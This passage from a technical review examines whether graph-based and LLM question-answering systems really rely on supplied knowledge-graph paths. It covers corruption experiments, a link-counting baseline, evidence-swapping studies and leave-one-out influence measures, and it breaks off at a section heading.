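ATS is the average of *s* over all triples in the corrupted graph, *T*′, where *s* is the scoring model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a triple is to belong in ConceptNet. The scoring model comes from the same work by Li and colleagues as the triple score for the 2020 path generator. The original graph scores 0.940 rather than 1 because the scoring model is imperfect.

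Edge deletion removes nearly all the triples but still scores 0.933 on this measure for CommonsenseQA, because the ten that survive are intact. Both kinds of relation replacement are bound to score low, because they choose relations that the scoring model rates low. Two further measures compare the structure of the graphs one relation at a time, so a low value does not mean that entities lost their connections. Relation swapping, for example, scores low on both even though it leaves every pair of entities connected as before.

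### Accuracy on the corrupted graphs

The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The "no graph" row is for a text-only model. Where the two ATS values for learned replacement differ, the table gives MHGRN's.

| Graph | ATS: CommonsenseQA / OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA: RN | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: RN | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
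| Original | 0.940 / 0.934 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 0.831 / 0.857 | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 0.329 / 0.269 | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 0.505 / 0.620 | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 0.933 / 0.923 | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Learned replacement | 0.314 / 0.248 | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

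On OpenBookQA, MHGRN scored six points higher than the text-only model, a difference of 30 of the 500 test questions. No corruption lowered its score by more than five questions. The strongest evidence comes from edge deletion, where the model still scored 67.60% with only ten triples left in the graph. The facts available at test time therefore cannot account for most of the six points.

The gain may have come from training, because the text-only model is a separate model and training a text encoder alongside a graph component can change what the encoder learns. MHGRN also combines each entity's own vector with the messages it receives, so entities in the answer choice can still influence the score when they have no links. The gain may also have been partly luck. Chan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later averaged several runs with RoBERTa on OpenBookQA and got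 68.87% with MHGRN and 68.73% without a graph, a difference of less than one question. If the graph barely helps, corrupting it can't lower accuracy much.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the contents of the graph mattered. MHGRN's gain was 3.8 points, or about 47 of 1,241 questions, and each of the four simple corruptions removed it. The loss grew with the amount of corruption. MHGRN fell to the text-only score once relation replacement had changed 60% of the triples, or once relation swapping had changed all of them. Chan and colleagues found much the same when they shuffled the names of relations or entities across the graph. MHGRN with BERT-Base fell from 57.48% to 52.89% with relations shuffled and 53.63% with entities shuffled, against 53.13% without a graph. A model using the 2020 path generator with RoBERTa fell from 72.58% to 70.08% and 70.51% respectively, against 69.65% without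 a graph.

Edge deletion left MHGRN 2.4 points below the text-only model. A frozen model can do worse on a graph unlike those it was trained on than a model trained without graphs. A fall in accuracy after corruption therefore shows that the graph affects the model's answers, but not that the model reasons with it as a person would.

### How the learned corruption kept accuracy high

With learned replacement, MHGRN scored 55.52% on CommonsenseQA, keeping 56% of its gain, although the scoring model rated the average triple as unlikely. Raman and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models do not use graphs in a human-like way. But the program's reward depended on the correct answers, so training could have taught it to encode clues to those answers in the relations.

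Suppose MHGRN scores a choice higher if it has a NotDesires link to an entity in the question. The program could learn this and put the NotDesires label on the kinds of links that tend to lead to correct choices. Each triple would be nonsense to a reader, but the pattern of relations would still help the model pick correct choices. The model would then rely heavily on the graph, but a reader could not learn why from any displayed path.

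Ordinary relation replacement produced triples that were about as unlikely (an ATS of 0.329), but it had no reward for accuracy and it erased the whole gain on CommonsenseQA. MHGRN therefore tolerated nonsensical triples that a program had selected for accuracy, but not nonsensical triples in general. The result proves that a model can answer correctly from triples that make no sense, so a correct answer does not prove that the path is sensible. The result does not show how the model used the original graph.

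Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph's vectors with zeros or random numbers to check whether the models respond to the graph at all. The figures are for MHGRN.

| Control | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Graph vector of zeros | 53.99 | 66.40 |
| Random graph vector | 52.48 | 65.90 |
| Random entity and relation vectors | 54.03 | 64.85 |

On CommonsenseQA the controls scored about as well as the text-only model and worse than learned replacement. On OpenBookQA they reduced the number of correct answers by between 8 and 16, whereas deleting almost every triple had reduced it by two. The model may have relied on the entity vectors on OpenBookQA and hardly at all on the links between them. If so, the graph component contributed something to its answers, but the paths contributed very little.

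### What people made of the displayed paths

The experiment's argument depends on people finding the corrupted graph senseless, so the team checked this too. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took the path with the highest attention for every answer choice. Three people rated each path for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and that choice), and the team combined the ratings by majority vote. The averages range from 0 to 1.

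| Graph | CommonsenseQA: readability / usability | OpenBookQA: readability / usability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 / 0.081 | 0.357 / 0.111 |
| Learned replacement | 0.353 / 0.115 | 0.199 / 0.100 |

The original graph's scores are poor, given that the model had answered all of these questions correctly. Some of its paths were good. For example, on a question about what type of cards James chose instead of printed ones, the path went from "print" to "handwritten" by an Antonym link. In the corrupted graph, that link became NotDesires, and the raters gave the path zero on both measures.

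On CommonsenseQA, however, the corruption made almost no difference to readability, and usability went up slightly. By this measure, the corrupted paths made about as much sense to people as the originals, which weakens the argument on the same question set where learned replacement kept part of the gain. Raman and colleagues suggest that CommonsenseQA's paths held up because its questions come from ConceptNet, so even a random piece of the graph tends to overlap with them. They also found that some replacements had corrected errors in the original relations. Alternatively, the original paths may already have been so hard to follow that corruption could hardly make them worse.

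Agreement between the raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two later rating studies by Chan and colleagues had kappas of 0.21 and 0.13. With so few questions and so little agreement, small differences between the average ratings are not meaningful, but the low ratings overall are harder to dismiss.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2020 path generator's ratings of almost 90 out of 100. The lowest possible rating counted as 20 out of 100 in that study but counts as 0 here, and the raters, instructions and method of combining ratings also differed. The generator wrote new paths after training on a graph without RelatedTo links, whereas MHGRN chooses among existing links and uses a coarser set of relations. For example, Feng and colleagues merge Synonym into RelatedTo and HasPrerequisite into HasSubevent, which can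 make a displayed path vaguer than the triple it came from. Generated paths may well be easier to read, as Becker and colleagues found when the same annotators judged both kinds, but we cannot estimate the size of the difference by comparing these two studies.

### A model that counts links

If a model can still answer correctly when the relations are scrambled, its graph component may be doing something simpler than following a chain of reasoning. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the simplest component that could perform the same function.

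They first retrained three published models, MHGRN, QA-GNN and the older path-based KagNet, with a pruning method that removes weights a model can do without. Accuracy did not fall, and for MHGRN it rose from 71.11% to 72.66%. In all three models, the method could remove almost the entire layer that takes in the entities' initial vectors. QA-GNN still needed the part that encodes each link's type. The models could evidently learn to answer as well as before with almost no information about which concept each node represents. This doesn't prove that the unpruned models ignored that information, because pruning takes place during training and shows only what a model can learn to do without.

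From these findings the team built the Graph Soft Counter (GSC). It gives each link a number between 0 and 1, which depends only on the relation and on the types of the two nodes: question entity, answer entity, other entity, or an extra node for the question and choice as a whole. It then repeats two steps:

1. Add to each link the current number of the node it comes from.
2. Set each node's number to the sum of the links that lead into it.

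All nodes start at zero. After two rounds, the extra node's number is the graph score, which the system adds to the text encoder's score.

The fungus question illustrates this, with "fungus" and "geological feature" as the question entities. The example uses invented link values and leaves out links in the other direction. A link to the extra node is worth 0.1 from a question entity and 0.2 from an answer entity. An AtLocation link from a question entity to an answer entity is worth 0.4, and a reversed IsA link between the same types is worth 0.3.

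- **"Toenails".** The graph contains only the AtLocation link from "fungus". In the first round, "toenails" gets 0.4. In the second, its link to the extra node grows to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The two question entities add 0.1 each, so the graph score is 0.8.
- **"Cave", with the same single link.** The numbers are identical, so the graph score is again 0.8.
- **"Cave", after an editor adds (cave, IsA, geological feature).** "Cave" now gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 in the first round. Its link to the extra node grows to 0.9, and the graph score is 1.1.

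The counter ranks "cave" first in the last case because "cave" has one more link of a type that adds to the score. It has no information about what a cave is, and would give "toenails" the same 1.1 if the graph wrongly listed toenails as a geological feature.

The next table compares test accuracy when the text encoder is RoBERTa-large. In the last column, the encoder is a version of RoBERTa that also receives relevant science facts as text.

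| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with science facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 68.69 | 64.80 | 78.40 |
| MHGRN | 71.11 | 66.85 | 80.6 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41 | 67.80 | 82.77 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48 | 70.33 | 86.67 |

GSC has about 3,000 trainable parameters outside the text encoder, compared with 2.8 million for QA-GNN. Its lead on CommonsenseQA is only about 13 questions, so the safer conclusion is that it matched QA-GNN there. An even simpler version, which counts how often each type of link occurs and feeds the counts into a small neural network, reached 74.13%.

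GSC was most accurate when its graph contained only entities mentioned in the question or the answer choice. Adding up to 256 other entities lowered accuracy slightly, to 73.89%. So on these questions, a model can get the full benefit of the graph without the paths that look most like explanations, which run through unmentioned concepts such as "moist place".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their counter interpretable because anyone can print the number on every link. The numbers are faithful, since they add up exactly to the graph score, but they are a poor explanation of why one answer scores higher than another. The nine link types with the highest numbers in the published list all connect two entities within the question. These links are much the same for every answer choice, so they raise all the scores by similar amounts and do little to separate them.

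### Does the success of a counter mean that other models count?

Two models can reach the same accuracy by different methods. GSC's correct answers overlapped more with those of QA-GNN and MHGRN than with those of text-only models. But these three graph-based models used the same graph and text encoder, so some overlap was likely anyway.

Questions with a negation are a better test. The counter's link values do not depend on the question's wording, so if the entities stay the same, an added "not" can affect the counter's answer only through the text encoder. QA-GNN's gain of 4.6 points on such questions fell to 0.9 when Yasunaga and colleagues removed the links between the graph and the extra node for the question. MHGRN gained only 0.6 points. QA-GNN therefore seems to combine text and graph in a way that counting cannot reproduce.

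Readers need relation names to make sense of a path, but QA-GNN did only slightly worse without them in its attention and messages. Its accuracy on the development questions fell from 76.54% to 75.61%, or by about 11 questions.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

The problem may lie as much in the question sets as in the models. A multiple-choice model only has to rank four or five options, so a weak clue that favours the right one is enough. CommonsenseQA contains such a clue, because the choice that crowd workers invented may lack the ConceptNet link that the other four share. A program that only counts links could rule that choice out without knowing what the words mean, raising its chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four. Links to the question's other words may then separate the remaining choices. Feng and colleagues mention that the official CommonsenseQA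 leaderboard no longer displays models based on ConceptNet.

A model has less room for shortcuts when the graph is its only source of evidence and it must find the answer among thousands of entities. *Less is More* (2024) describes such a model, which fills in missing triples and receives no question text. Its score on one graph fell only from 0.567 to 0.564 when the researchers added random false links, but its performance dropped sharply when they deleted true triples. By contrast, MHGRN performed almost as well on OpenBookQA after nearly all the triples were removed. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways.

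### Average accuracy and individual answers

All these experiments measure accuracy over a whole test set, while a displayed path is supposed to explain one answer. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. If a corruption turned 40 right answers into wrong ones and 38 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy on OpenBookQA would fall by only 0.4 points, even though 78 answers had depended on the graph.

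Large changes of this kind do occur between models with similar accuracy. Chan and colleagues compared BERT-Base alone with a model that adds the 2020 path generator. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose only from 55.44% to 56.65%, but 10.64% of the questions were right only with the graph component and 9.43% only without it. About one question in five therefore changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of this is chance, since separately trained models always differ. Two runs of GSC each got about 74% of the questions right, but both were right on only 69%.

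Some paths may therefore have mattered even if the average stays flat, and if it falls, the paths that mattered may not be the ones displayed. For RN and MHGRN, we can only guess whether the path with the highest attention influenced the answer until someone alters that path alone.

The results also may not carry over to language models that receive paths as text. RN and MHGRN represent each relation as one of a few dozen learned codes, which training can put to any use. A large language model associates the words "is located in" with a meaning before it sees any graph, so a false or scrambled triple may affect it differently.

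## Removing, replacing and diluting the evidence given to language models

A language model that associates France with the euro can answer "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" without any graph. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to illustrate a basic problem with path explanations. If the prompt contains the path from Paris to France to euro, the model gives the same correct answer whether or not it uses the path.

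Researchers can test whether a model relies on the graph in its prompt by altering the graph and asking again, but the result depends on what they alter. Suppose a model answers "euro" with or without the path, but "French franc" when the franc replaces the euro in the graph. The model did not need the path, because it could answer from memory, but it follows the graph when the graph contradicts its memory. Removing the path would reveal only the first of these facts, and replacing the answer only the second.

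### Correct, missing and unrelated graphs

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six language models on 125 questions about Wikidata, in 16 experiments with 30,841 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A reference query identified each question's answer path. The standard prompt contained 50 triples, made up of that path and true facts about nearby entities. In other conditions, Canedo left out the graph or replaced it with the graph from another question.

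The models received either a strict prompt, with instructions to answer using only the provided facts, or a permissive one, with instructions to combine those facts with their own knowledge. The table shows F1, which here measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

| Graph in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
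| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

One caveat is that the 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which only asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. The other two permissive scores share a prompt and differ by 0.396, which shows that the contents of the graph affect the answers on average.

Most of that difference comes from losing useful facts. The models scored only 0.068 lower with an unrelated graph than with none, and the change of prompt could account for some or all of this. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with an unrelated graph than with none (0.387 against 0.334 for GPT-5). The correct answers given with an unrelated graph came mainly from parametric knowledge. The score was 0.551 on questions that a model could answer unaided and 0.006 on those it could not.

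A graph therefore matters a great deal for some questions and may be unnecessary for others, and the average does not identify which ones.

Under the strict prompt, accuracy falls almost to zero without the right facts. Much of this drop reflects the instruction rather than reliance on the facts, because models did not give answers they could have recalled. With the correct graph in the prompt, such a model might give the answer it recalls only because a matching name appears in the graph. The graph would then affect whether the model answers, but not which answer it gives.

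The strict prompt also fixed the response format, which Canedo's scoring program read more easily than free text. We therefore can't tell from the two scores for correct graphs how much the strict instruction itself hurt performance. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the program had a fallback for free text, and to raise it by 0.039 when Canedo turned the fallback off. Both results were statistically significant, so more data would not settle the question.

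### The retracted comparison

Canedo initially concluded that graphs harm performance on long questions. On four-hop questions, the models scored 0.208 with the graph and 0.545 without it. On three-hop questions, the graph seemed to lower the score by 0.082. But the conditions with a graph used the strict prompt, while the baseline let the models use their own knowledge.

This comparison changed the graph and the instructions at the same time, and Canedo retracted the conclusion. The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use only the provided facts seems pointless in a prompt that provides none. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 at three hops and 0.147 at four. The four-hop estimate comes from 12 questions and could be due to chance.

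Many of the "correct" graphs also lacked the complete answer. Of the 117 questions whose answers could appear in a graph, only 92 had graphs that contained all the correct answers. These included all 46 one-hop questions but only 4 of the 11 four-hop questions. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program that built the graph misidentified him and supplied triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model could answer this question correctly only by using parametric knowledge, so a model that followed the strict prompt could not answer it correctly.

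The effect of question length also can't be isolated, because all the one- and two-hop questions came from one dataset, LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones from another, QALD. With the strict prompt and a graph, the models scored 0.710 on the LC-QuAD questions and 0.270 on the QALD questions. Without a graph and free to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.231 on LC-QuAD and 0.427 on QALD. So the QALD questions had the poorer graphs, but the models were better able to answer them from their own knowledge.

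A graph could still lower accuracy. Even with the permissive prompt, four-hop accuracy was lower with a graph (0.425) than without one (0.545). But this comparison again involves 12 questions, incomplete graphs and two different prompts.

### Diluting the facts around the path

In another experiment with four of the models, Canedo kept the answer path and the total of 50 triples but replaced a growing share of the surrounding facts with facts from another question's graph. Replacing all of them changed F1 by 0.003. The models were probably not compensating for a loss with parametric knowledge, because F1 also changed little (+0.015) on the 48 questions they could not answer unaided.

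The models also answered about as well without the surrounding facts. On the 77 questions that Canedo tested with three graph sizes, F1 was 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and the differences could be due to chance. Scattering the path's triples through the prompt had no measurable effect either.

A path can therefore be enough to answer from, and adding irrelevant facts to it does little damage. However, the "path" in this experiment averaged 23 triples, far more than the explanations that systems usually display, so nearly half of even the most diluted prompt was useful. The irrelevant facts also all came from a single unrelated question. They may be easier to ignore than a retriever's mistakes, which tend to resemble the right facts.

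### What the quoted evidence shows

Under the strict prompt, each model had to give its answer and then quote the triples it had used. Canedo measured the share of quoted triples that matched one in the prompt. The paper calls this "faithfulness", but it only partly checks groundedness, because a model could recall the answer "euro" from training and then quote a triple from the prompt that mentions it.

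On average, 85% of the quoted triples matched. In the dilution experiment, the matching share fell from 91.4% to 88.8% while accuracy stayed flat. By the paper's definition, this drop means that more quotations matched nothing in the prompt. Canedo interprets it as the models citing irrelevant triples more often, but an irrelevant triple from the prompt would still count as a match.

Canedo also asked the models to quote the evidence before answering, an order in which the quoted triples can influence the answer. The share of matching quotations rose by 2.8 percentage points, but F1 fell by 0.021. Both changes are small, and they don't suggest that quoting better evidence leads to better answers.

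The scores for different graph formats support the same conclusion. Turtle, a compact notation for triples, led to the highest accuracy of the seven formats but the lowest share of matching quotations.

### One question with five graphs

Pham and colleagues altered the evidence more systematically. They took 4,028 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 and built five versions of the graph for each, keeping the question and its four answer options the same. The options were the true answer, a replacement answer, "Insufficient information to answer" and another distractor.

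| Version of the graph | What changes | Effect on the Paris question | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | Paris leads to France and France to the euro | Euro |
| Severed | A necessary triple disappears | The link from France to the euro is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar distractors | Entities of the same type as the answer appear | The French franc appears as a former currency | Euro |
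| Hub distractors | Entities with many links appear | Europe and Berlin appear | Euro |
| Swapped | Another entity replaces the answer | France's currency is now the French franc | French franc |

Average accuracy over the five versions is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the graph. A model that ignored the graph and recalled every true answer would score 60%, because it would be right on three of the five versions. The language model in the main experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged 57.17% with the graph in its prompt.

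The results for each version are more informative. The model chose the right answer for 62.76% of the intact graphs and "insufficient information" for 55.41% of the severed ones. In the other 44.59%, it must usually have picked an entity despite the broken path. It may have remembered the answer or guessed from the remaining facts.

Every question appears with all five graphs, and 62.76% and 55.41% add up to 118.17%. The model must therefore have made the right choice in both cases for at least 18% of the questions, answering when the path was complete and declining to answer when it was not. This share could be as high as 55.41%.

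High accuracy on severed graphs does not by itself show that a system uses evidence well, because a system that abstains too readily will also score well whenever abstaining is correct. One retrieval method that Pham and colleagues tested, modelled on a system called FAICO, reached 69.86% accuracy on severed graphs but only 31.33% on intact ones.

### Relevant facts can be insufficient

Pham and colleagues next tried to help the language model by marking which facts mattered. They kept the same facts and trained a small neural network to score each one's relevance to the question. They then added the scores to the prompt, along with notes on which facts share an entity.

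| Version of the graph | Facts only | With relevance scores | With relevance scores and abstention gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Severed | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |
| Similar distractors | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |

The relevance scores helped when the graph contained the answer but hurt when the path was broken. If the link from France to the euro is missing, the fact that Paris is the capital of France is still relevant, because it is part of any complete argument, but it does not establish which currency France uses. Marking such facts as important seems to have made the model more likely to answer when it should have abstained.

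Every triple in a displayed path can be relevant to the question even though the path as a whole fails to support the answer, because relevance applies to each fact separately and sufficiency applies to the whole set. For example, the single triple placing fungus in a cave is relevant but not sufficient to support the answer.

The abstention gate tests sufficiency by using the same small network to estimate whether the whole graph supports an answer. If the estimate falls below a threshold, which Pham and colleagues chose on 300 separate questions, the system outputs "insufficient information" without calling the language model. Average accuracy over all five versions rose to 62.78%, compared with 57.17% for the plain facts.

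The gate caused the improvement on severed graphs, so this result does not show that the language model got better at detecting a missing link. The gate also rejected some complete graphs that contained plausible alternatives, which lowered accuracy on similar distractors below its original level.

When written out as text, about 99% of the severed graphs contain the words "Unknown entity". The network learned from pairs of intact and severed graphs, so the gate may detect this phrase instead of a missing link. The language model may also have used the phrase, in which case 55.41% overstates how well it would notice a missing link in an ordinary graph. But the phrase cannot explain the harm done by the relevance scores, because it was present with and without them.

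In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) use a query instead of a learned estimate to test whether the supplied facts are sufficient to answer a question. Their system uses similar training questions to predict which relations are needed to answer a new one. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", it predicts the relations that lead from a person to a marriage record and from the record to each partner. The facts pass the test if following those relations through them produces an answer.

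An answer that passes can still be wrong, because the system may have predicted the wrong relations. On the test questions, answers that passed were right 81.5% of the time for WebQSP and 62.1% for CWQ. Also requiring the query to return exactly one answer raised these figures to 89.8% and 95.9%, but only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions met this standard.

A path can also be sufficient to produce an answer and still be false. Jwa and colleagues built a second check that compares a fact with other facts connecting the same two entities. It caught 83% to 100% of the contradictions they inserted, but they had placed most of these where a second connection existed. In the compact sets of facts selected for WebQSP and CWQ, only 2.5% of facts between named entities had a second connection, so the check would have little to compare most of them with.

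### Memory and supplied evidence

Replacing the answer in the evidence tests a model's reliance on that evidence in a way that removing the path cannot, because the model is unlikely to recall an answer that an experimenter has just invented. Researchers have mostly done this with text. *FIDES* (2026) describes tests that use questions with strongly memorised answers. The experimenters edit a passage to contradict the memorised answer, then run each question with and without the passage. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) created 99,094 examples by replacing answers with other entities of the same type, partly to train models to prefer the supplied text. Both papers use "faithfulness" to mean following the supplied text.

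If a model changes its answer to match an edited passage, the answer depended on the passage in that test, but this does not show that the model needed the original passage, which agreed with its memory. Experimenters can avoid a conflict between the passage and the model's memory by changing all the names together. For instance, *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes versions of a multi-hop question set in which each entity is renamed consistently across the questions, triples and documents. The model then has to find the answer in the supplied material, without a familiar answer competing with it.

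In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find out how much familiar names help. They turned 100 Wikipedia introductions, on subjects such as the Apollo programme, into templates with 12 questions each. For every question, they made ten fictitious versions with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the invented details consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order.

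All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Familiarity clearly helps, but a model that correctly answers 92% of questions about an invented world can work from the text it is given.

The mistakes rarely came from copying a remembered answer. When the models got an invented reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer to the original version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names may help indirectly, for example by making it easier to keep track of who did what.

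Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was tested both in this study and in *GRACE*. Its accuracy here was 86.34% on the invented texts, only 2.74 points lower than on the real ones. But in a *GRACE* run that always consulted the graph, its accuracy fell from 60.90% on intact graphs to 42.38% on swapped ones. The two tests differ in many ways. *GRACE* uses triples instead of prose, and its swapped graphs also mix one altered fact with familiar entities, while the true answer is among the options. Tighidet and colleagues found a similar effect of mixing. As they replaced more of the entities in a text, accuracy fell until about half had changed and then partly recovered.

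The model followed the swapped graph in 42.38% of cases. The remaining answers do not measure how often it relied on memory, because some may have been "insufficient information" or the extra distractor.

This conflict matters for systems that decide from the question alone whether to consult a graph. One such system in *GRACE* skipped the graph for 68.42% of questions, mostly those it predicted the model could answer unaided. Accuracy on swapped graphs fell from 42.38% to 32.72%. If a graph corrects something the model has memorised, such a system is likely to miss the correction.

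### Asking a model to suppose that its evidence is bad

*GRACE* and Canedo's experiments change the evidence given to the model. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "intervention" for changing what the model is told to assume. Their system, Ca2KG, first has the model answer a question from a retrieved graph. It then prompts the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the facts were poor, and then to assume that it used the facts badly. The retrieved facts stay the same throughout, so changes in the answer cannot show which facts the model relied on.

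Ca2KG addresses the problem that models can be confident when their evidence is poor. On three-hop questions about films, GPT-3.5 with a standard retrieval system answered 17.7% correctly, and its stated confidence was off by an average of about 82 percentage points. Ca2KG raised accuracy to 89.6% and reduced the average confidence error to 5.5 points.

The method's causal terminology overstates what it calculates. The final step tells the model to give each answer a probability equal to its share of the three responses, and to use the same probabilities for all three prompts. The formula penalises answers whose probability varies between prompts, but these instructions prevent any variation, so the confidence score is simply the proportion of responses that agree. Checking agreement can give a useful warning, but a model can give the same remembered answer three times without using the graph.

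The tests of Ca2KG used the older models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3. The most capable models in the other experiments are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models now outperform all three. Removing a path should change fewer answers from a model that can answer more questions without one. El Khatib and Difallah reported high scores for GPT-5.5 without a graph, which fits this expectation. But newer models may also be better at following supplied evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, and removal tests would not detect that.

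### Losing a relation or losing a name

Removing an answer path usually removes the answer's name from the graph as well. Canedo's unrelated graphs remove the path, the answer and nearly everything else about the question. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model used something in the graph, but that something could be the name "euro" rather than the relation between France and the euro.

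A model could do well on much of *GRACE* without following any relations in the graph, even though every answer would depend on the graph. It could simply choose whichever option appears in the graph, or "insufficient information" if none does. It would then choose "euro" for the intact graph and "French franc" for the swapped one. It would also correctly abstain on the severed graph, provided that the missing triple was the only one to mention the euro.

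The version with similar distractors is harder to answer by matching names. In the Paris example, the graph contains both the euro and the French franc, and only the relations "currency" and "former currency" distinguish them. Accuracy with plain facts was 62.14%, almost the same as the 62.76% with intact graphs. This is modest evidence that the language model did more than match names. The evidence would be stronger if the added entity were always one of the options, as it is in this example.

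### Scrambling the relations

A better control would keep the answer's name in the graph and change only the relations. The 2020 experiments on older graph-based models included corruptions of this kind, but a language model knows what relation names mean, so it needs a separate test. A complete experiment would compare at least three conditions with the same prompt: the intact graph, a graph with the same entities but scrambled relations, and a graph without the answer path. If *A* is accuracy in each condition, then

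relation share = (*A*<sub>intact</sub> − *A*<sub>scrambled</sub>) / (*A*<sub>intact</sub> − *A*<sub>removed</sub>)

estimates how much of the path's benefit depends on the relations. With invented accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30%, the share would be 10 / 50, or 20%. The other 80% of the benefit would survive as long as the entities remained in the graph.

Scrambling a graph can produce nonsense, however, which a model might ignore or refuse to answer from. Swapping two sensible relations avoids this. For example, a graph might list the euro as France's currency and the French franc as its former currency. Swapping the two relation names keeps every word in the prompt but changes the supported answer from the euro to the franc. A model that reads the relations should change its answer too. Using invented countries and currencies would prevent it from answering from memory.

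Jwa and colleagues make a similar change in their tests on family stories, replacing one family relation with "friend", "neighbour" or "coworker" and keeping the people the same. The questions ask how two people are related, so the answer is a relation such as "grandmother" rather than a name in the graph. This makes it harder to succeed by picking out a familiar entity.

Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, ran a scrambled-relation control, but for a different task. They gave language models 100 problems in battery research and asked for hypotheses about how to solve them. Each problem came with a graph of 15 to 18 triples, such as one linking a cause of failure to a possible remedy. In one condition, they kept the entities the same and randomly shuffled the relation names among the triples.

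The main measure was the share of the graph's relation types that the hypothesis reflected. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this score was 0.187 higher with the real graph than with the scrambled one. It was 0.010 higher for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.080 lower for Mistral-7B. Sourav and colleagues conclude that Gemini makes meaningful use of relations. They also write that scrambling strongly degraded Mistral's output, but Mistral scored higher on this measure with the scrambled graph.

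The measure is not well suited to the control. It counts a relation type as present if the hypothesis contains certain keywords, such as "coating" for a remedy or "improve" for an outcome. Scrambling the relation names within a graph leaves the set of types unchanged, so a hypothesis could attach every relation to the wrong entity and still get a full score. Gemini's large difference shows that scrambling affected what it wrote, but not that it followed the original relations correctly. Writing a hypothesis also has no single correct answer, so the result does not give a relation share for question answering.

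Canedo's comparison of formats provides some indirect evidence on question answering. The five formats with readable relation names, such as "country", had F1 scores between 0.580 and 0.589. The two that gave only Wikidata's code numbers for relations, such as P17, scored 0.503 and 0.495. Readable names therefore seem to help, mostly on one-hop questions, but the formats without them still scored around 85% as high.

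This does not mean that relations contributed only 15%, because the formats also differed in syntax and the models may have learned from their training data that P17 means "country". *UltRAG* (2026) reports a test that addresses the second problem by giving each relation a random number for every question. The share of questions with a correct answer hardly changed, from 92.66% to 93.90%. But the system still received each relation's name and description, so the test only shows that it did not need Wikidata's own numbers. Random numbers without the names would remove the relations' meaning but keep the entities and the links between them.

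## Measuring which part of the graph influenced an answer

Altering a whole graph can show that a model's answers depend on it, but someone reading a single answer needs to know whether the displayed path influenced that answer. Researchers usually test this by deleting one piece of the graph at a time and recording how the answer changes. This measures influence more directly than attention weights do, but it can miss paths that the model uses. An influential path may also make no sense to a person.

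### Removing one piece at a time

Suppose a model has a graph *G* and gives answer *a* to question *q* with probability *p*(*a* | *q*, *G*). A piece *u* of the graph can be a node, a triple or a path. Its leave-one-out importance is the drop in probability when the model has to answer without it:

importance(*u*) = *p*(*a* | *q*, *G*) − *p*(*a* | *q*, *G* without *u*)

If deleting a path lowers the probability of "cave" from 0.90 to 0.60, the path's importance is 0.30. A negative score means the path made the answer less likely.

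An explanation may cite several pieces of evidence, which together form a set *E*. Two further scores apply to the whole set:

comprehensiveness(*E*) = *p*(*a* | *q*, *G*) − *p*(*a* | *q*, *G* without *E*)

sufficiency gap(*E*) = *p*(*a* | *q*, *G*) − *p*(*a* | *q*, *E* alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the answer becomes much less likely when the cited evidence is removed. The sufficiency gap is near zero if the answer is about as likely with only that evidence as with the whole graph. Sufficiency here describes the model's behaviour, not whether the facts logically establish the answer. If a model gives "euro" a probability of 0.90 from memory, without any graph, even an irrelevant path could have a gap of zero. The gap is therefore informative only when compared with the result for an empty graph.

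### Two paths that each score zero

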